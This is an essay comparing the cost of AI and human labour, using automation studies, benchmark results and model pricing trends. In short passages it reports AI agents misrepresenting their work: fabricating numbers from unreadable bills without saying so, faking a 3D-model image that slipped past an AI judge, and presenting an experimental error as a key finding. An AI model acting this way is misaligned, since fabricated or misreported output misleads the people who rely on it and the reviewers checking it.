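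They started from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations, and narrowed its nearly 20,000 tasks to 420 that a vision system might do. (Thompson, a co-author, later gave the number as about 1,000, but the paper counts 420.) They then surveyed people who knew the tasks about how accurate a worker has to be, and estimated the cost of a system that accurate. Since the system would do the work as well as the person, they could compare the two on cost alone.

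Engineering was the fixed cost, at $1,765,000 to build a system and $242,840 a year to maintain it. The costs of collecting data and training the system rose with the accuracy required, and the cost of running it rose with the amount of work. The researchers assumed each system would last five years and compared its total cost with five years of wages and benefits for the time workers spend on the task.

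At the prices of the time, firms would have found it worthwhile to automate tasks that accounted for 23% of the wages paid for vision work. People were cheaper for the other 77%, which supports Hanke's claim that AI costs too much "in many cases", at least for this one kind of AI.

The engineering cost figure came from a single project, which forecast numbers over time and did not involve images. However, the result doesn't depend heavily on that figure. When Svanberg and colleagues varied their cost assumptions one at a time, including cutting engineering to a fifth of the original figure, the share never rose above 33%. It reached 49% when they assumed free data, free computing and only a small engineering team.

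### The bakery and the bread factory

Fixed costs explain most of the result. In an example from the paper, a small bakery considers buying a camera system to check whether its ingredients have spoiled. It employs five bakers at $48,000 each, and checking ingredients makes up about 6% of their duties, so the system could save at most about $14,000 a year in wages. Maintaining the system would cost 17 times that, not counting the cost of building it.

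A larger bakery could spread the same cost over more workers. Building and maintaining the system costs about $596,000 a year, averaged over five years, while each baker's checking costs $2,880 a year in wages. A firm would therefore need at least 207 bakers to recover the engineering cost alone. Svanberg and colleagues use "minimum viable scale" for the point where the two costs are equal. Thompson contrasts the corner bakery with a Wonder Bread factory that makes more than 70 million loaves a year, where the same system might pay for itself.

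Few firms are large enough to recover the cost of automating most of their vision work. A company with 5,000 employees is bigger than 99.9% of American firms, yet Svanberg and colleagues estimated that it could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work. If a single system could do each task for the whole country, the share of vision pay worth automating would rise from 23% to 88%. They doubted that this would happen soon, because a system that finds broken bones in X-rays may not find cancer in ultrasound images, firms may refuse to share their data, and a supplier has to win over customers one by one.

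Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* describes the two phases of automation that the group expected from these estimates. Firms would first automate the tasks already worth automating, causing considerable disruption. Progress would then slow until AI became much cheaper or suppliers found new ways to sell it.

Two years later, members of the group revised the estimate in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026). Their model lets firms automate part of a task, as when AI sorts normal scans from abnormal ones and a radiologist examines the abnormal ones. For firms that build their own systems, they found that automation was worthwhile for 10.8% of pay for vision tasks, of which only 2.4% came from full automation. More than 99.99% of firms would automate nothing, because nearly all firms are small. The 10.8% isn't directly comparable with the earlier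 23%, because the new model counts only the visual part of each task and requires a separate system for every judgement within it. A truck driver's vehicle inspection, for example, involves about 20 judgements.

Partial automation often makes more economic sense than full automation because the last improvements in accuracy cost the most. In one example, AI makes a yes-or-no judgement, such as whether a part is defective. A small system replaces 80% of the human work. Raising that to just 91% takes four times as much data, five times as many training steps and a model twenty times larger.

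Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often cheapest even in the long run. Their own estimates for shared systems weaken that conclusion. If one system served the whole economy, full automation would be cheapest for vision tasks that account for 95.8% of the pay for such work. So a supplier with thousands of customers can often afford the last few points of accuracy that are too expensive for one firm.

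### What the 23% measures

Svanberg and colleagues' 23% is a share of the wages paid for vision tasks, though people have often misreported it as a share of all jobs. Vision tasks make up 1.6% of pay in American businesses outside farming, and the ones worth automating account for about 0.4% of pay.

They also found that about 36% of jobs include at least one vision task, and 8% include at least one that was worth automating. But a worker in that 8% might lose only a small part of the job, since vision tasks make up between 2% and 30% of any occupation. The bakers in the example would still have 94% of their duties.

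Some of the confusion began at MIT. MIT IDE's *New Research May Calm Some of the AI Job-loss Clamor–For Now* (2024), from the university's Initiative on the Digital Economy, said that AI would soon displace "only one-quarter of potential tasks–and jobs". MIT CSAIL's *Rethinking AI's impact*, from its computer science laboratory, gave the figure correctly as a share of wages, then restated it as "about one-fourth of the jobs where vision is a key component". Both versions make the finding sound far more alarming than it was. It would be the opposite mistake to infer that the other 77% of jobs are safe from AI, because the researchers didn't study language models, robots or any other kind of automation.

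The economist Daron Acemoglu used the 23% in an estimate of AI's effect on economic growth that he circulated in 2024. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) multiplies the fraction of the economy's tasks that AI affects by the average saving on each. According to a critique, *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, he took an estimate by Eloundou and colleagues that about 20% of tasks are exposed to AI and counted 23% of those as worth automating, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks. If AI cut the cost of those tasks by a quarter, for example, productivity would rise by a little over 1%. If all the exposed tasks were counted, the same calculation would give 5%.

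He multiplied Eloundou and colleagues' estimate of exposure to language models by the 23% figure for vision systems that each firm builds for itself. He therefore applied the economics of the bakery's camera to work such as drafting letters.

### Why language models differ

The corner bakery doesn't have to build a system to have AI draft a letter to its flour merchant. It can pay by the token for that one letter, while the AI supplier spreads the cost of training over all its customers, much like the shared national system in the vision studies. Thompson accepts that the fixed-cost barrier is lower for such models.

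Svanberg and colleagues had also noted in 2024 that skill with language seems to carry over between settings better than skill with images. Firms also already hold large stores of text in emails and customer chats, which makes it cheaper to adapt a model to their needs. The researchers still expected many firms to need some fine-tuning, meaning further training on the firm's own material, to teach a model about their products, so some fixed cost remains.

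Once a firm can start using AI cheaply, the cost depends more on how often the AI produces usable work. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, using 6,648 tasks from O*NET that involve text. They had GPT-5 write realistic examples of each task, then collected answers from 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025. People with at least six months' experience in the relevant occupation made 60,845 evaluations of the answers, without being told that AI had written them.

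The evaluators scored each answer from 1 to 9, as a manager would. A score of 7 or more meant the firm could use the answer without editing. Across all the models, 60% of answers passed, about 50% were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better. Thompson says the most capable models produced usable work about two-thirds of the time. The pass rate ranged from 50% for legal tasks to 69% for written tasks in installation, maintenance and repair.

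The pass rate fell by only about 6.6 percentage points when a task would take a person ten times as long. This is encouraging for automation, but Mertens and colleagues didn't measure cost, so it doesn't answer Flight's argument that agents become disproportionately expensive on long tasks. The models were also given all the necessary information and wrote a single answer of at most 700 words. In an office, somebody may have to find that information first, and much of the work involves opening files or going back and forth with colleagues.

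The researchers also included only tasks on which GPT-4 estimated that AI could save at least 10% of a worker's time, so the tasks weren't a random sample of all work. In *How will AI automation hit*, Murray quotes Mertens warning that the success rates don't show what share of tasks firms can or should automate today.

The best models have been improving by about eight to ten percentage points a year. Mertens and colleagues estimate that if this continued, the models would succeed on 88% to 97% of such tasks by 2030. The researchers treat this as an upper bound because growth in computing power may slow.

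### The break-even rule

A success rate of two-thirds may be enough to save money or not nearly enough, depending on what the failures cost. Suppose a firm lets AI attempt a task first, pays somebody to review the result, and has a person redo every failure from scratch. Let *h* be the cost of having a person do the task, *p* the AI's success rate, *c* the cost of running the AI once and *v* the cost of the review. The firm always pays for the run and the review, and it pays for a person in the fraction of cases that fail, so the average cost per accepted result is:

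*c* + *v* + (1 − *p*) × *h*

AI pays if this is less than *h*, the cost of giving the task to a person in the first place. Subtracting (1 − *p*) × *h* from both sides leaves:

*c* + *v* < *p* × *h*

In other words, the run and the review together must cost less than the success rate times the human cost. The break-even cost, the most the run can cost, is *p* × *h* − *v*.

If a person does a task for $60 and AI succeeds at it two-thirds of the time, each AI attempt saves an average of $40 of human work. If review costs $15, the firm breaks even when the AI run costs $25. It then spends $25 on the run, $15 on review and an average of $20 on redoing failures, which adds up to the original $60.

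The limit changes considerably with each of the numbers:

| Case | Human cost | Success rate | Review cost | Most the run can cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $60 | 2/3 | $15 | $25 |
| Cheaper human work | $30 | 2/3 | $15 | $5 |
| More expensive human work | $120 | 2/3 | $15 | $65 |
| Less reliable AI | $60 | 1/2 | $15 | $15 |
| More reliable AI | $60 | 9/10 | $15 | $39 |
| Quicker review | $60 | 2/3 | $5 | $35 |
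| Slower review | $60 | 2/3 | $40 | $0 |

If review costs $40, using AI doesn't save money even if running it is free. The same is true in the original example if the success rate falls to 25%, or if a person could do the task for $22.50. A firm might therefore use AI for a consultant's report but not for a routine form, even if both use the same number of tokens.

The rule sets the limit on a run's cost too low, because a person can often repair a failed answer faster than they could redo the task. In the survey by Mertens and colleagues, a score of 4 to 6 meant that an answer was useful after editing. At most a tenth of all answers scored lower, so at least three-quarters of the failures were worth editing. If repairing a failure costs $20 instead of $60, the most that the run can cost rises from $25 to about $38.

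The rule is too generous because it leaves out the fixed cost, which the savings on each task also have to cover. The bakery and the factory therefore still differ, but by less.

It also matters whether a firm can predict the failures. Thompson points out that a two-thirds success rate could mean that AI always does some tasks well and others badly, or that it does any given task well only some of the time. If a firm knows which tasks AI always gets right, it can skip reviewing those, and the run can cost up to the full $60. If the failures are unpredictable, the firm has to review everything and the limit is $25. A firm may have to spend a lot on testing to learn which is true of its own work.

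### When review misses errors

The rule assumes that the reviewer catches every failure, but a tired reviewer who has just approved twenty good answers may approve a bad one. Let *k* be the share of failures that the reviewer catches and *L* the average loss from one that gets through, such as a refund or a lawsuit. A person redoes the failures that the reviewer catches, and the firm bears the loss from the rest. AI then pays if:

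*c* < *h* − *v* − (1 − *p*) × [*k* × *h* + (1 − *k*) × *L*]

If the reviewer in the $60 example catches 90% of failures, one task in thirty goes out with an unnoticed error. If each of these errors costs the firm $300, the most it can spend on the AI run and still break even falls from $25 to $17. Above $810 per error, the firm loses money even if the AI is free.

A fair comparison also has to include workers' mistakes. If a worker makes an unnoticed mistake in one task out of a hundred, including the tasks redone after AI fails, the loss per mistake at which free AI stops saving money rises from $810 to about $1,025. If workers make such mistakes more often than the AI and its reviewer together, expensive mistakes become a reason to use AI.

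The firm may do better without review when errors cost little. A reviewer who catches every error costs $15 per task and sends a third of the tasks back to be redone, for a total of $35 per task. Without review, errors cost an average of a third of *L* per task, which is less than $35 if *L*, the average cost of an error, is under $105. A shop might accept that risk for product descriptions, since a customer who spots a mistake can ask about it. A hospital could not accept it for drug doses, so the cost of errors could keep people doing that work long after token prices stopped mattering.

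## Does AI cost more than a person for the same work today?

The evidence seems to conflict at first. Some companies' AI bills have exceeded their budgets or even their payrolls. But when researchers gave AI and people the same computer tasks in 2025, an AI attempt cost at most a few dollars on average, while a person cost tens or hundreds of dollars. The bills don't show how much work the companies got for their money, and the cost per attempt doesn't show how many attempts fail or how long people spend checking for failures.

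### What companies spend on AI

The best-known remark about AI bills comes from Bryan Catanzaro, who heads applied deep learning at Nvidia. In April 2026 he said that for his team, "the cost of compute is far beyond the costs of the employees". Axios' *AI can cost more than human workers now* printed the remark without figures, and the headline on Rogelberg's article generalized it to say that AI is more expensive than human workers. But Catanzaro's team works on AI, so it needs a great deal of compute whether or not AI does any of the staff's work. Its compute bill therefore doesn't show that AI is an expensive substitute for its staff. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's VP of deep learning says AI workers are already far beyond* notes that Catanzaro didn't specify whether he meant total spending or the cost of an average worker's output. The writer guessed total spending, which seems right.

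According to Rogelberg, Uber's chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, said the company had used up its 2026 budget for AI coding tools by April, after using leaderboards to encourage employees to adopt them. (Axios called it the full AI budget.) Spending a year's budget in about four months means Uber's forecast was too low by a factor of roughly three. It doesn't show what the same programming would have cost without the tools, and a leaderboard gives people a reason to use AI even when it doesn't help. Microsoft had also pushed its staff to use AI, and then cancelled most of its licences for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. It moved the staff to GitHub Copilot, so it replaced one AI tool with another.

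Amos Bar-Joseph, who runs Swan AI, boasted on LinkedIn about his Anthropic bill and said he was "scaling with intelligence, not headcount". Axios doesn't give the amount of the bill or a payroll to compare it with. But if he is right, his company is buying AI instead of hiring people, and the example counts against Hanke's claim however large the bill is.

The investor Mark Cuban came closer to comparing AI with a salary. *Mark Cuban says AI won't take your job anytime soon* (Fore, 2026) reports that two other investors, Jason Calacanis and Chamath Palihapitiya, said on a podcast that AI agents were costing more than $300 a day in some cases, or over $100,000 a year. Cuban called this the "smartest counter" he had seen to predictions of mass replacement, at least in the short term. The annual figure assumes that an agent runs every day of the year. At $300 a day, an agent that ran only on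 250 working days would cost $75,000.

The bigger gap in Cuban's argument is that we don't know how much work $300 a day buys. An agent that costs $100,000 is worth buying if it does three $80,000 jobs, but not if it does only one. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models on sale, costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026). At those prices, $300 pays for reading 30 million tokens and writing 1.5 million. No employee handles that much text in a day, although an agent rereads much of the same material. Palihapitiya was also describing a budget for his top developers, so he was paying for the agents in addition to the developers.

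An AI bill can therefore exceed a payroll even when AI is much cheaper for the same work. Suppose a translation agency pays five translators a total of $400,000 a year to translate 2.5 million words, or 16 cents a word. It then spends $600,000 on AI to translate 100 million words, or 0.6 cents a word. Most of those words are in manuals and product reviews that nobody would have paid a person to translate.

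High spending on AI doesn't necessarily protect jobs either. Rogelberg reports that Meta planned to lay off about 8,000 people, partly to "offset the other investments we're making". If those investments were mainly in AI, the high cost of AI was part of the reason for the planned layoffs, which is the opposite of what Hanke expects.

### Professional tasks

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which presents OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks, has the most complete comparison of costs for the same work. It compares the cost of 220 of its tasks with and without AI. A person needed 404 minutes on average, which cost $361 at the median wage for each occupation. GPT-5 was 474 times cheaper, at about 76 cents per attempt at the price OpenAI charges customers. A later model, GPT-5.4, matched or beat people 83% of the time on the test.

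That ratio ignores quality, so Patwardhan and colleagues also added the cost of review and rework, using the same arithmetic as the break-even rule. Reviewers took 109 minutes on average, at a cost of $86. Without being told who had produced which piece of work, they preferred GPT-5's to the human expert's 39% of the time. A person would have to redo the other 61%, so the average cost per accepted result is:

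$0.76 + $86 + 0.61 × $361 ≈ $307

GPT-5 therefore saved about 15%. The same calculation for OpenAI's older models gives these averages, against $361 for the expert working alone:

| Model | How often reviewers preferred its work | Saving before review and rework | Average cost with review and rework |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 5,172 times cheaper | $402 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1,265 times cheaper | $342 |
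| o3 | 35.2% | 480 times cheaper | $321 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 474 times cheaper | $307 |

GPT-4o was the cheapest model to run, at about 7 cents per attempt, but the only one that cost more to use than having the expert do the task alone. It saved an average of $45 of expert work per task, and reviewing its output cost $86. At these wages and review times, a model has to produce better work than the expert about 24% of the time to save money, even if its tokens are free.

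GPT-5's cost advantage doesn't depend on cheap tokens either. The expert would have been cheaper only if one attempt had cost more than about $55, some seventy times the actual price. If OpenAI sells tokens below cost, as sceptics of the AI boom suspect, its loss on each one would have to be implausibly large to reverse the comparison.

Some assumptions favour the expert. Patwardhan and colleagues counted GPT-5's work as a failure unless the reviewer preferred it to the expert's, but an employer might accept something slightly worse. Other experts who re-examined the losing work rated only about 29% of it bad or catastrophic. An employer willing to use the rest would have to redo about 18% of the tasks, for an average cost of about $151. The calculation also leaves out the cost of reviewing the expert's work, though a manager would often review it.

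Other assumptions favour AI. The calculation leaves out losses from catastrophic mistakes, such as giving a wrong diagnosis or recommending fraud. These occurred in about 3% of the losing work, or roughly one in 55 of all pieces of work. The instructions also gave the models everything they needed, and GPT-5 did worse when the researchers removed details such as where to find the data. An employee's salary covers the time spent finding such information. Brand and Burnham (2026) conclude in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that even high scores on tests like GDPval wouldn't mean AI could take over whole professions, because the tasks are too self-contained.

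If wages and review times stayed the same, GPT-5.4's higher success rate of 83% would make AI cheaper than a person unless a single attempt cost more than about $214. The 83% includes ties, which the 2025 calculation did not, so the two results aren't strictly comparable.

In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) found that AI agents cost much less than freelancers for the same tasks, but they did not count the cost of review and rework. They hired 48 freelancers, three for each of 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design, and gave the same tasks to four AI agents. The freelancers charged an average of $24.79 per task. The researchers could estimate costs for only two of the agents, which averaged $0.94 and $2.39 per task, or about 4% and 10% of the freelancers' average.

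However, the agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than the freelancers', and the average costs include failed attempts. If the $2.39 agent succeeded half the time and a freelancer redid the failed tasks, using the agent would save money only when checking each result cost less than about $10, or 40% of the freelancer's fee.

Some of the failures would be expensive to catch. One agent couldn't read the amounts on images of bills, so it made up plausible numbers and put them in a spreadsheet without saying so. A reviewer could catch this only by comparing the numbers with the bills, which is most of the original task.

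Wang and colleagues let the freelancers use AI, which provides some direct evidence of how long checking its work takes. Freelancers who used AI for a single step worked 24.3% faster than people without it, while those who gave it the whole task were 17.7% slower, largely because they had to verify and debug the results. Only about a quarter of the freelancers' work sessions involved AI, and AI did the whole task in only a quarter of those, so the 17.7% figure comes from about three sessions, too few to support a general rule.

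### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on longer and more varied projects, including architectural plans, animated advertisements and video games. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 of them for *Remote Labor Index*, mostly by buying finished work from freelancers, and recorded the client's instructions and the fee for each. The average project took a person 28.9 hours and cost $632.60, but half cost $200 or less. Evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version in place of the freelancer's. By March 2026, the best agent had met that standard on 4.17% of the projects.

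In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. The agents often submitted files that wouldn't open or unfinished work, such as an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. An attempt cost $2.34 on average and never more than $30. The average fee was about 270 times the average cost of an attempt.

A client who tried Manus first would still probably have lost money. Its successful projects were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, so the client would have saved about $7 in fees per attempt. After paying for the average run, the client would have had less than $5 left to cover checking the work. The evaluators took 11.4 minutes per judgement, which would cost $11.40 at $60 an hour.

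Mazeika and colleagues' own measure of savings, "autoflation", is more favorable to AI. It uses the cost of the cheapest acceptable version of each project and leaves out the cost of failed attempts and of checking the work. It would be accurate only for a client who knew in advance which projects AI could do.

AI's success rate has since risen quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, about twice as high as Claude Opus 5.5 or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

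The Center for AI Safety also raised the spending limit for newer models from $30 to $50 per project, and to $150 for Fable 5 because its tokens cost more. Each project could run for up to 24 hours, with a second AI agent criticising the work until it passed review or the budget ran out. These limits are not average costs, but they are no longer negligible compared with a freelancer's fee.

At the average fee, a 15.8% success rate saves about $100 per attempt. Fable 5 was therefore worth trying only if the run and the check together cost less than about $100, so a run that used its full $150 lost money even without the cost of checking. At 41.3%, the saving rises to about $261, which would leave $111 for checking if Fable 5.2 also used the full $150. On a $200 project, however, the saving would be only about $83, less than the cost of such a run, and the client would do better to hire the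 freelancer directly.

These estimates assume that AI is as likely to succeed on an expensive project as on a cheap one. The projects Manus completed successfully in 2025 paid about $287 on average, less than half the average fee for all projects, so it saved less than this method would estimate. If the same is true of the newer models, the estimates are too high.

The freelancers also charged less than the professionals in GDPval, with fees that work out to a little over $20 an hour, compared with about $54. The same AI could therefore cost less than an American accountant but more than a freelance animator.

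Clients can't yet avoid the cost of checking AI's work by having AI check it. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until it agreed with human evaluators about older models. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as the humans did. In one case, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom it was supposed to model in 3D. A judge had to open the 3D file to notice the fake, and AI judges often can't operate the software well enough to do that.

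Mazeika and colleagues excluded categories of work that AI could already do, such as content writing, which makes the index harder for AI than freelance work as a whole. But they also excluded projects that require teamwork or conversations with the client, which makes it easier.

### Work inside a company

Staff at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested whether AI could do their jobs. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models regular tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by the standards they apply to employees. The models had to find information and use tools as an employee would. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average in October.

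Hong and colleagues stress that 65% is still a fail, because a manager would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. GPT-6 Astra, for example, ran an experiment on other models and gave them so few tokens that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented this mistake as a key finding about what those models could do. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that the two newest models and four others had also failed to meet the standard.

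If AI never produces an acceptable result on a task, it can't replace a person at any token price, though its drafts may still be worth correcting. Epoch had already dropped one task, making basic charts, from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time. Epoch now partly automates that task in its daily work.

AI looks much more competitive on cost in programming. In *Agents on Rails*, Kryukov and Petrov (2026) tested models on 21 tasks in Ruby on Rails, a set of tools for building websites. Fable 5.1 solved the task in 58 of 63 runs. The 63 runs cost $75 in total, or $1.29 per successful run. The study didn't time any programmers, but one who costs $60 an hour would have to finish a task in under 80 seconds to match that price, not counting the cost of checking the code.

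Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), industry analysts at SemiAnalysis, think the best models are already too expensive for some work, writing in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that "many tasks already can't justify paying for Fable 5.2". Their test covers fields where they expect the strongest models to be most valuable, such as chip design, law and finance, and the top scorer, GPT-6.2 Astra, got only 19.3%. But they don't compare the cost of AI with wages, and for many tasks where Fable 5.2 is too expensive, the sensible alternative may be a cheaper model rather than a person.

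### Which work costs more with AI

Hanke's claim holds most clearly for physical work. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) found that robots can do three-quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, mostly in limited settings, but can compete with people on cost for only 0.3% of job tasks. If robot prices keep falling at their past rate, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%.

For computer work, AI also costs more than a person where it rarely meets the required standard, as with most of Epoch's tasks and most freelance projects in 2025. It can cost more even when it succeeds fairly often, if a person can do the task cheaply and the AI's work is slow to check, as with copying figures from a stack of bills.

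Hanke's claim is wrong for well-defined tasks that take a person hours, that AI usually gets right and that someone can check much faster than they could do them. On the GDPval benchmark in 2025, GPT-5 was slightly cheaper than professionals, even after review and rework. AI has a larger cost advantage in routine programming and basic charts. For freelance projects, whether AI is cheaper now depends on the fee, the model and how much the client lets the model spend.

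IT Home's version of Hanke's claim, that AI costs more "in many cases", is therefore right. But he blamed the water, power and capital that AI consumes, and for office work that explanation is mostly wrong. In the 2025 tests, the customer paid between a few cents and a few dollars for an average attempt, and most of the cost came from people checking the work and redoing it. Halving the price of GPT-5's tokens would have saved an employer 38 cents on a $307 task, while raising its success rate from 39% to 49% would have saved $36.

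## Is AI work getting cheaper or more expensive?

The cost of running AI on a task is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens used. A given level of ability keeps getting cheaper. But the newest models and agents often use more tokens because customers give them harder work, so the cost per task can still rise.

Suppose an accounting firm pays $10 per million tokens and uses 100,000 tokens to answer a client's tax question, which costs $1. The price then falls tenfold, to $1 per million, and the firm starts using an agent to prepare whole tax returns. Each return takes 2 million tokens, twenty times as many as the question did, so it costs $2. Answering the original question would now cost 10 cents.

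Testing Hanke's claim also requires comparing AI's cost with a worker's wage. If an accountant earning $60 an hour needs ten minutes to answer the question and three hours to prepare the return, the AI's cost has fallen from 10% of the accountant's to about 1%, even though the AI now costs more per task.

### The same ability for less

A 2025 Epoch AI study tracked how cheaply later models could match the scores of well-known earlier models on six tests. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 33% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, at $37.50 per million tokens. In December 2024, a much smaller model, Phi 4, scored 53% at 12 cents per million tokens. Epoch AI estimated that the price of matching GPT-4's score had fallen 40-fold per year. For other tests and scores, the annual fall ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold. The steepest falls were the most recent, and Epoch AI was less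 sure they would last.

Those prices are per token, so they understate the cost of using models that reason at length before answering. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) instead multiplies each model's token price by the number of tokens it used to complete a test. Between April 2024 and November 2025, among the models that offered the best value, the cost of reaching a given score fell about 5-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 12-fold on competition mathematics.

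The estimated fall for software engineering was also about 5-fold, but it rests on 13 data points, and the 90% confidence interval runs from a 32-fold fall to a rise of nearly half. Of the three tests, this one has the weakest evidence, although it matters most for jobs because it is closest to the work an employer would give an agent.

Gundlach and colleagues also estimated how much of the fall came from technical progress. They looked at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of the chips. For these models, the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of just under five each year. After allowing for cheaper hardware, they attributed a roughly threefold yearly fall to better algorithms, a broad category that includes training data and model design. If they are right, each year an answer of the same quality needs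 about a third as much computing as the year before, and so less of the power and chip time that Hanke calls scarce.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates faster gains in algorithmic efficiency, about sixfold a year. It combines many tests into a single scale, which allows comparisons between models that were never given the same test. The estimate covers the computing needed to train a model to a given ability, which is a fixed cost, while an employer's bill depends more on the marginal cost of each answer.

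Developers can spend more on training a model to make it cheaper to run. They can train a small model for unusually long, or on a larger model's answers, so that it performs like a larger one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that cutting the computing per answer tenfold this way takes ten to a hundred times as much computing for training. That may be worthwhile for a supplier with billions of requests to serve. This trade, along with cheaper hardware and changes in pricing, helps explain why prices have fallen faster than algorithms have improved.

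List prices for AI models fall more slowly than the price of a fixed level of ability, because the models sold at those prices keep improving. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026, or roughly threefold a year. Prices for the cheapest class of models halved every 1.1 years, yet a cheap model in 2026 can do much more than a cheap model in 2023.

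### The best models cost more

A company that always buys the best model may never see its bill fall. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the top-scoring model on their tests rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. Each trend rests on only five to seven record-setting models, so the exact rates are uncertain. Costs rose because the record-setting models were often larger and reasoned for longer. On GPQA Diamond, about half of the measured progress came with higher spending.

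Costs from late 2026 show how much a buyer can save by settling for slightly less. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, runs them on a set of tasks in areas such as office work, programming and science, and combines the results into an index. Artificial Analysis' *Meta*, a comparison of that company's models, gives these figures:

| Model and effort setting | Index score | Average cost per task |
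|---|---|---|
| Muse Wonder (max) | 44 | $6.95 |
| Muse Wonder (high) | 41 | $4.56 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (max) | 37 | $2.39 |
| Muse Ember (max) | 36 | $0.14 |
| Muse Ember (xhigh) | 34 | $0.12 |

Wonder costs about fifty times as much as Ember and scores eight points higher. Ember came out about two months after Spark 1.3 and scores one point lower, at a seventeenth of the cost. A company satisfied with Spark 1.3 in September could have cut its AI bill by more than 90% in November by switching to Ember, while moving up to Wonder would have nearly tripled the bill.

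Under the break-even rule, Wonder is worth the extra $6.81 on a task a person would charge $60 for only if it succeeds at least 11 percentage points more often than Ember. On a $600 task, it needs an advantage of just over one point. The index scores aren't success rates on a particular employer's work, so they can't show which model that employer should buy.

Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, 2.5 times as much as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra used fewer tokens, so the cost per task rose by only about 60%, and by about 15% on a separate set of programming tasks. Because models differ in how many tokens they use, a change in the price per token can overstate or understate the change in the cost per task.

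Anthropic's top models also became more expensive to run. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 cost 20% more per task than Fable 5 because it wrote about 1.7 times as many tokens. The increase would have been much larger without a 75% cut in Anthropic's price for rereading text its system had already processed, which saved about $1.40 per task. This cut weakens Flight's argument about long tasks, which relies on the cost of such rereading.

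Buyers could still get the older level of ability for less. In July, Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026) rated Claude Opus 5 as equal to Fable 5, which had appeared only weeks earlier, at a 26% lower cost per task. Buyers can also lower the effort setting, which limits how long a model works on a problem. Moving Fable 5.1 from its highest setting to its second-highest cut the cost per task from $3.76 to $2.72 and lowered its score from 66 to 65.

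These costs can be compared only within one version of the index. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* now lists that model's cost as $6.24 per task, up from $3.26 in September. The model's token prices haven't changed, but the firm has changed the tests. It also doesn't report what people would charge for the same tasks, so its figures don't show whether AI is getting cheaper relative to human workers.

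### Ord's hourly cost

The philosopher Toby Ord compared AI agents with people in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, published in December 2025. He used data from METR, a research group that measures the length of the tasks AI agents can complete. METR defines a model's time horizon as the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. Claude Opus 4.1, for example, had a time horizon of about two hours for software tasks.

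Time horizons have grown exponentially, and Ord wanted to know whether costs had grown even faster. If agents could do tasks three times as long each year for three times the money, they would stay as competitive with people as before, but if the cost rose tenfold, they would become less competitive. He therefore calculated an agent's hourly cost by dividing the cost of a task at the model's time horizon by the number of hours the task would take a person.

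Ord used a METR chart that shows how each model's time horizon grows with its budget per task. He looked for the point where the hourly cost was lowest, and a later point where the model was close to its limit, so that 10% more spending lengthened the time horizon by only 1%. He did not use METR's total spending, because METR often lets a model keep working long after more computing has stopped helping.

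At their cheapest, the agents cost from 40 cents an hour (Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) to $40 an hour (OpenAI's o3), compared with $120 an hour for the human software engineers. The agents cost far more near their limits. Grok 4 rose to $13 an hour, and o3 cost $350 an hour on 90-minute tasks. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 an hour on two-hour tasks.

By the break-even rule, an agent that fails half the time has to cost less than $60 an hour, half the engineers' rate, even if checking its work costs nothing. On these figures, o3 and GPT-5 were too expensive for the longest tasks they could do.

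Ord found that models with longer time horizons tended to have higher hourly costs. He called this "moderate evidence" that hourly costs were rising exponentially, and concluded that practical use of agents would lag further behind what METR's tests showed was possible. But he also listed serious weaknesses in this evidence. His chart covered few models, he hadn't plotted hourly cost against release date, and METR had estimated the costs of o3 and GPT-5 from the prices of an older, expensive model. Using the correct prices could make the estimates for those two models several times lower.

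### The reply to Ord

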